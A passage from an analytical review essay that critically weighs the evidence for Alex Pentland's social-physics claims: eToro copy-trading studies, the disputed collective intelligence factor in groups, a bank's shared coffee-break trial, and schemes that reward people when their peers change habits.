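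To learn how users chose whom to follow, the researchers compared each trader a user began to mirror with one she was not mirroring. Popularity predicted the choice far better than recent performance did, with coefficients of 15.68 and 0.34. The ratio depends on how the researchers scaled the two measures, and eToro's rankings may have put popular traders in front of users who had no special preference for them. Even so, popularity was a poor signal, since its average correlation with a trader's performance over the previous 30 days was only 0.11.

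Users who often changed whom they followed did better than those who kept the same list. The authors call the first group "explorers" and think that changing their lists often helped them stop following traders who had become popular but were no longer doing well.

The 2025 paper did not exactly replicate Pentland's earlier work. The 2011 results came from euro/dollar trades during a period of rapid growth, while the 2025 paper covers a range of currencies in a later and more settled period. The earlier and later percentages also cannot be compared directly, because they measure returns differently. Joseph and colleagues divide profit by the full value of the currency traded. The 2012 paper seems to divide it by the trader's own stake, since its 5.8 million trades add up to only $47 million, or about $8 each. For someone betting 50 times her stake, losing 61 basis points on the full value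 would mean losing about 30 per cent of her own money.

The 2025 paper also did not test whether moderate, varied copying does better than trading alone or following the crowd, so the 30 per cent claim remains neither confirmed nor refuted. The new results do weaken the broader message that copying pays. Mirroring, the only form of social trading that had looked profitable in 2012, did much worse than users' own decisions in 2013. The results strengthen the warning about echo chambers, because people were following the crowd when they chose whom to copy. The success of the explorers fits Pentland's advice to keep looking for new ideas, although changing sources often is different from having varied sources at any one time.

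### When popularity is a sensible guide

Following popular people is sometimes reasonable. In *Popularity and Performance* (2014), Krafft, Zheng and colleagues studied 24,587 eToro users over 100 days in late 2011. They found that good results attracted more new followers to traders who already had followers than to unknown traders with similar results.

Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016) proposed an explanation in *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, a larger study of 57,455 users. A user first picks a candidate with a probability proportional to the candidate's popularity, then looks at the candidate's recent results before deciding whether to follow. Suppose one trader has 90 followers and poor recent results, while another has 10 followers and good ones. If users accept a candidate with good results 60 per cent of the time and one with poor results 40 per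 cent of the time, the two traders gain new followers in a ratio of 36 (90 × 0.4) to 6 (10 × 0.6). The popular trader still gets 86 per cent of them.

This can be rational if popularity summarises what earlier users learned. Pentland and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, a large group following the rule will reach sound collective beliefs even though each member does very little work. Pentland co-wrote both papers, and the result gives his view of social learning a more precise basis than the magazine article did.

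But the proof assumes that some traders are lastingly better than others. Joseph and colleagues found that a trader's past performance did not predict his future performance. If so, the crowd has little lasting skill to identify, and a trader's popularity mostly reflects his earlier popularity. The 2016 paper's results hint at the same problem. In its second year of data, which runs into 2013, a rival model in which users looked only at popularity came closer to matching the paper's own model.

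The 2025 paper simulates a trading platform and concludes that users would do much better if they gave more weight to performance. But if past results do not predict future ones, it is hard to see why choosing traders by past results would help. In the simulation, followers receive the return that their chosen trader made the day before, and the performance score used to choose that trader may already include that day. Real followers cannot collect yesterday's profits, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit.

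### The network or the person?

Independent evidence gives some support to the value of varied sources. *Cunning of the Bulls?* (2026) analysed about 160 million posts on Stocktwits, a social network where amateur and professional traders share predictions. Predictions were more accurate for stocks that attracted users from different parts of the network, and for stocks with more varied discussion. The two effects were largely independent, so the more varied discussion did not explain most of the benefit of bringing together people from separate circles. The study did not measure whether anyone made more money.

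In the eToro studies, as in the Bell Stars research, people had chosen their own networks. A trader who follows a moderate, varied group may be more patient or experienced than one who follows the crowd, and might have earned the same return with any network. Researchers can adjust for age, experience or past returns, but not for caution or good judgement that nobody recorded.

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who receives what information. *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* describes such an experiment with clients of a financial brokerage. By comparing clients with a control group that received no information about a peer, the researchers could distinguish between learning from a peer's choice and wanting to own what the peer owned. Both affected investment decisions.

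*Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020), which Pentland co-wrote, provides the best evidence on his side for networks as a whole. In the first of two experiments, 719 people estimated the correlation in a series of scatter plots, some much harder to read than others. The researchers randomly assigned groups of 12 to work alone, in a fixed network, or in a network where each person could choose up to three others to follow and change their choice after every round. Compared with fixed networks, the changeable ones reduced individual error by 17 per cent and group error by 18 per cent. After people had time to adjust, the reductions were 36 and 40 per cent.

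A second experiment, with 702 people, showed how much this depended on feedback. The correlation between popularity and performance was 0.62 when participants could see everyone's scores, but 0.2 when they saw none. Because groups were assigned at random, these differences are good evidence that the freedom to change one's network, combined with feedback, improves judgement. But participants kept the same quality of information for ten rounds at a time, so someone who had done well was likely to do well again. eToro users could also see performance figures, but these were little help in predicting future performance.

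No single network is best for every task. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people's first guesses were far too high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because this kept the extreme guesses from dominating the average. Equal influence worked better when first guesses were more evenly spread. A manager tuning a network would therefore need to know what kind of mistakes its members were likely to make.

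*Algorithmically Mediating Communication to Enhance Collective Decision-making in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a controlled test of tuning. The researchers put 704 people into 44 networks to forecast real events, such as the price of bitcoin a few weeks later. Some networks stayed fixed, while in others one of three algorithms changed who could see whose forecasts. In the main test, specified in advance, none of the algorithms significantly improved accuracy. A later analysis favoured an algorithm that protected people with extreme views from influence and showed their forecasts to those in the middle, but the benefit was no longer significant when the researchers measured error in other ways. The groups got only 228 of 440 yes-or-no predictions right, barely better than guessing, so their members may have had little useful knowledge to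 share.

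## Smarter groups, coffee breaks and rewards through peers

Traders on eToro mostly copied strangers, but Pentland's advice to employers and governments concerns people who deal with one another in person. The evidence for that advice comes instead from experiments on small groups, a trial of coffee breaks at a bank, and schemes that pay people when their friends change a habit.

### A general intelligence for groups

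People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, a paper that Pentland co-wrote, asked whether the same is true of groups. Psychologists describe the pattern in individuals with a *common factor*, a single score for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the correlation among different tests. In its simplest form the model is:

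score on a task = loading × common factor + whatever is peculiar to that task

A task's loading measures how closely results on that task follow the factor. If scores are standardised, the correlation between two tasks equals the product of their loadings, so tasks with loadings of 0.5 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.30. Ability, effort or just a good mood on the day could make a group do well at everything, and the model does not identify which is the cause.

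In the first experiment, the researchers measured people's individual intelligence and randomly assigned them to 40 groups of three. Each group spent up to five hours on varied tasks, then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. One factor, which the researchers call *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance. A group's *c* correlated with its checkers result at 0.52, while its members' average intelligence did not reliably predict that result. In a second experiment, with 152 groups of two to five, the researchers found a similar factor.

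The figure of 43 per cent sounds more impressive than it is. With five tasks, an average correlation of 0.28 produces a first factor of about (1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5, or 42 per cent, so the larger number mostly restates the smaller one. Five unrelated tasks would give 20 per cent, and chance alone could push that to about 28 per cent by the paper's own benchmark. The factor also tracks some tasks far better than others:

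| Task in the first experiment | Correlation with *c* | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing a text together | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

Even these correlations are somewhat inflated, because each task contributes to the *c* score. A group's typing performance also predicted its checkers performance almost as well (0.44) as *c* did.

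Across both experiments, groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and if more of them were women (0.23). The researchers attribute most of the second correlation to women's better scores on the eyes test. Groups in which a few people dominated the conversation had a lower *c* (−0.41). Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

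According to Lee Rainie's review in Issues in Science and Technology, the book ranks equal turn-taking as the largest factor in a group's intelligence. The evidence for that ranking is weak. Only some of the groups wore the badges that counted speaking turns, probably a few dozen at most, judging by the reported significance level. When the researchers analysed turn-taking, social sensitivity and the share of women together, only social sensitivity was statistically significant.

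The contrast with individual intelligence is also easy to exaggerate. *c* had a correlation of 0.15 with members' average intelligence, 0.19 with the highest-scoring member's intelligence, and 0.26 with members' skill at reading emotions. With fewer than 200 groups, differences this small could easily arise by chance.

### Why researchers dispute the factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the factor explains little of the variance in many tasks, which fits the figures for brainstorming and moral reasoning. They also suspected that some groups had barely tried, and a few such groups doing badly at everything would be enough to make unrelated tasks look related. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data do not support treating members' effort and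 ability as statistical artefacts.

Part of this disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" covers. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley lists effort among the processes that produce collective intelligence, along with a group's strategy and its use of members' skills. A manager would want to know which groups work hard at whatever they are given, but few people would call that effort "intelligence". There are also other ways to get teams to work harder than evening out who talks.

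Bates and Gupta's experiments posed a stronger challenge. They tested 106 groups in Britain and India and found a similar factor, which accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in one experiment and 50 per cent in another. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) report in *High-performing teams* that members' individual IQ explained around 80 per cent of the differences in group intelligence in those experiments. Turn-taking, social sensitivity and the share of women had no significant effect. Both sides find that a group good at one task is often good at another, but they disagree about whether this amounts to more than having clever members.

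An earlier review of 19 samples, Rowe, Hattie and Hester's *g versus c* (2021), found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. Loyalty to a theory may explain some of this, but Woolley's teams also gave groups between five and eleven tasks, while the independent teams gave them between three and five. A general factor is harder to detect with fewer tasks.

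The review's pooled figures give little support to either side. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated with performance on a separate task at 0.26, half the value from the checkers game. The correlation for members' average IQ was lower, at 0.06, but only five samples had measured it. Earlier meta-analyses of ordinary research on teams had found a correlation of 0.28 between average IQ and group performance. By that comparison, an hour or two of group testing predicts performance about as well as averaging the members' IQ scores.

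The largest body of evidence for the collective intelligence factor, *c*, comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for the factor, and the way a group collaborated was the best predictor of *c*. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that collaboration was about twice as important as individual skill.

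Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out that these 22 studies were all the team's own, and that the analysis left out other published tests, most of which had results that conflict with it. The team also measures collaboration from its testing platform's logs of what each member does during the tasks. A group that works hard and divides the work sensibly during a test will score well on it, so the link between collaboration and *c* comes partly from measuring both on the same tasks.

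The newest independent test found evidence against the idea that equal turn-taking makes groups smarter. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave 105 pairs of Australian students pattern puzzles, trick arithmetic questions and a task that involved choosing DVD players that met a customer's rules. Members' individual intelligence correlated with the pair's score at 0.65. Intelligence, confidence and social sensitivity still predicted the score when the other measures were taken into account, but equal turn-taking did not. The pairs that gained most from working together shared the talking less equally than low-scoring pairs, perhaps because the partner who knew more took the lead.

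This design favours individual ability, though. All three tasks have right answers. In two of them, each person answered the question alone before discussing it, and the third was half of a puzzle test whose other half had measured individual intelligence. A pair also has less scope for turn-taking than a group of five.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the dispute. Woolley's tests include typing into a shared document without typing over one another, and there is a limit to how much one brilliant member can help a group do that. Researchers who use tasks like this will tend to find that coordination matters more, and individual intelligence less, than researchers who use reasoning puzzles. Office work requires both reasoning and coordination, in proportions that vary by job.

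Woolley's team has also moved to a more complicated model. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) again analysed 22 studies and found that a hierarchy with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning fits the data better than the alternatives. For a manager, the number of factors matters less than whether evening out a conversation improves the work. None of these studies shows whether it does, because none assigned some groups to talk more equally than others. Members may share the conversation because they are all competent, and if so, silencing the most talkative person in a weak group would do little to improve its work.

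### The bank's coffee breaks

Pentland's group did change something in the workplace and measure what followed. Pentland (2012) writes in *The New Science of Building Great Teams* that a call centre is a good place to start when setting teams up for success, because the skills are easy to identify and hire for and almost every aspect of performance is easy to measure.

The call centre belonged to Bank of America. One of the people who ran the study describes it in Cornerstone's *how wearable sensors measure employee happiness and productivity*. The badges showed that people in the most cohesive networks, whose colleagues all talked to one another, finished calls in half the time of people in the least cohesive ones. The researchers had expected the fastest workers to be those who spoke in a certain way on the telephone. About 80 per cent of the contact happened when lunch breaks overlapped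 by about a quarter of an hour. Pentland therefore advised the manager to give everyone on a team the same coffee break, although call centres normally stagger breaks to keep the telephones covered.

The trial had a comparison group, though apparently a tiny one. Cornerstone says the bank tried the new schedule on half of the teams. Discover reports that two teams had coordinated breaks, and that after three months teams with shared breaks were 15 to 20 per cent more productive than those with staggered ones. If those two teams were the half that Cornerstone describes, the comparison involved only four teams, and one good supervisor could account for much of the difference.

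Quickbase's *new research communication in an effective team* quotes different results from Pentland's 2012 article. Average call time fell by 8 per cent across the centre and by more than 20 per cent among the weaker teams. The larger fall could mean that shared breaks help struggling teams most, but it could also occur if the breaks did nothing, because the worst performers in any one period include many that were merely unlucky and tend to improve anyway. Shorter calls are also an imperfect measure of success, since a customer whose problem remains unsolved will ring again.

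The $15 million saving was originally a forecast. According to the 2012 article, the manager was changing the schedule at all ten of the bank's call centres and was "forecasting" that sum. The figure appears to come from simple multiplication. A 5 per cent cut in call time at the centre studied would have saved about $1 million a year, so an 8 per cent cut at ten similar centres would save roughly $16 million. In *Beyond the Echo Chamber* (November 2013), Pentland wrote that the new breaks had "saved the company $15 million a year". Rainie's review of *Social Physics* also presents the figure as a result of the study. The other nine centres may have saved that much, but the published accounts include no new measurements to show it.

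The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *did you know peer interaction improves productivity at work* describes a similar trial in Japan, where a call-centre team's productivity rose by 13 per cent after its members began taking breaks together. The team had been underperforming, so it too might have recovered without the shared breaks.

Even if shared breaks work, it may not be for the reason Pentland gives. He argues that people who meet more often learn one another's ways of doing the job. Discover's explanation is that the breaks let colleagues vent. Someone who has just complained to a friend about a rude customer may handle the next call better without having learned anything. The explanation affects what managers should do, since they would mix people from different teams to spread ideas but let friends sit together to relieve stress.

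In another of Pentland's examples, a company lengthened its lunch tables so that strangers would sit together, and he puts the gain in productivity at "an estimated 5%". MIT News also reports that more face-to-face contact raised productivity at a military installation and an IT consultancy. Pentland says he has studied dozens of organisations, but readers cannot judge these cases without knowing how many others changed their breaks or furniture and saw no benefit. Zaltz Austwick raised this problem when he complained of hearing only success stories.

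The group experiments and the workplace studies both depend on the badges. Random errors, such as occasionally missing a quiet speaker, usually make a real relationship look weaker. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because if badges pick up loud voices better than soft ones, a team with a few loud members will seem to have unequal conversations even when everyone speaks equally often. Blanchard and colleagues avoided this risk by counting turns from recordings.

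A manager could reasonably try shared breaks on this evidence, since they are cheap and staff will probably like them. But the evidence is much weaker support for Pentland's general claim that opportunities for contact are often the largest single factor in a company's productivity.

### Paying the friends

Pentland's scheme for rewarding a person's friends raises ethical objections, but he claims it works well. According to MIT News, he and his students compared ways of encouraging volunteers to change their exercise or diet. One scheme paid a volunteer a small sum for meeting her own goal, while another paid her the same sum only if her peers met theirs. Pentland reports that adding peer pressure made the programme "anywhere from twice to 16 times as successful".

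Such a wide range should make readers suspicious, because a ratio is unstable when the number it divides by is small. Suppose, with invented figures, that rewarding peers raises activity by 8 per cent and rewarding people directly raises it by 2 per cent, which makes the peer scheme four times as successful. If chance moved the second figure to 4 per cent, the ratio would fall to two, and at 0.5 per cent it would rise to 16, even though the peer scheme's own effect had not changed. A health service deciding whether to pay for the scheme needs to know the size of that effect, the cost of achieving it, and whether people are likely to keep exercising after the money stops.

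Results may also depend heavily on how close the peers are. In Pentland's own account of the Facebook voting campaign, nearly all the influence passed between close friends. An insurer that assigned its customers to one another as "buddies" would rely on much weaker ties, so the gains might be smaller.

Pentland's group had a more public success with a related scheme. In 2009, the American defence research agency DARPA placed ten weather balloons around the United States and held a contest to find them through social media. The MIT team won by promising money to people who reported a balloon and to those who had recruited them. Paying recruiters gave people a reason to spread the word, whereas anyone competing for a finder's fee alone would do better to keep quiet about the contest. But passing on a message once is much easier than changing one's diet, and a single victory cannot show how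 much the payments contributed.

### From offices to cities

Pentland extends the argument about contact to whole cities, where, MIT News reports, economic output "turns out to be highly correlated" with opportunities for face-to-face encounters. Some of that correlation may simply reflect population density. If the residents of two cities are equally productive but one city has twice as many people per square mile, that city will have twice the output per square mile and far more chance meetings. Output per person is therefore a better test, but even a strong correlation between that and contact wouldn't show which causes the other. Meeting more people may make workers more productive, or productive cities may attract newcomers and pay for the trains and cafés where people meet. A planner could use the correlation to estimate the output of a city with poor economic statistics, but to justify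 spending money on bringing residents together, she would need evidence from places where contact increased for reasons unrelated to the local economy.
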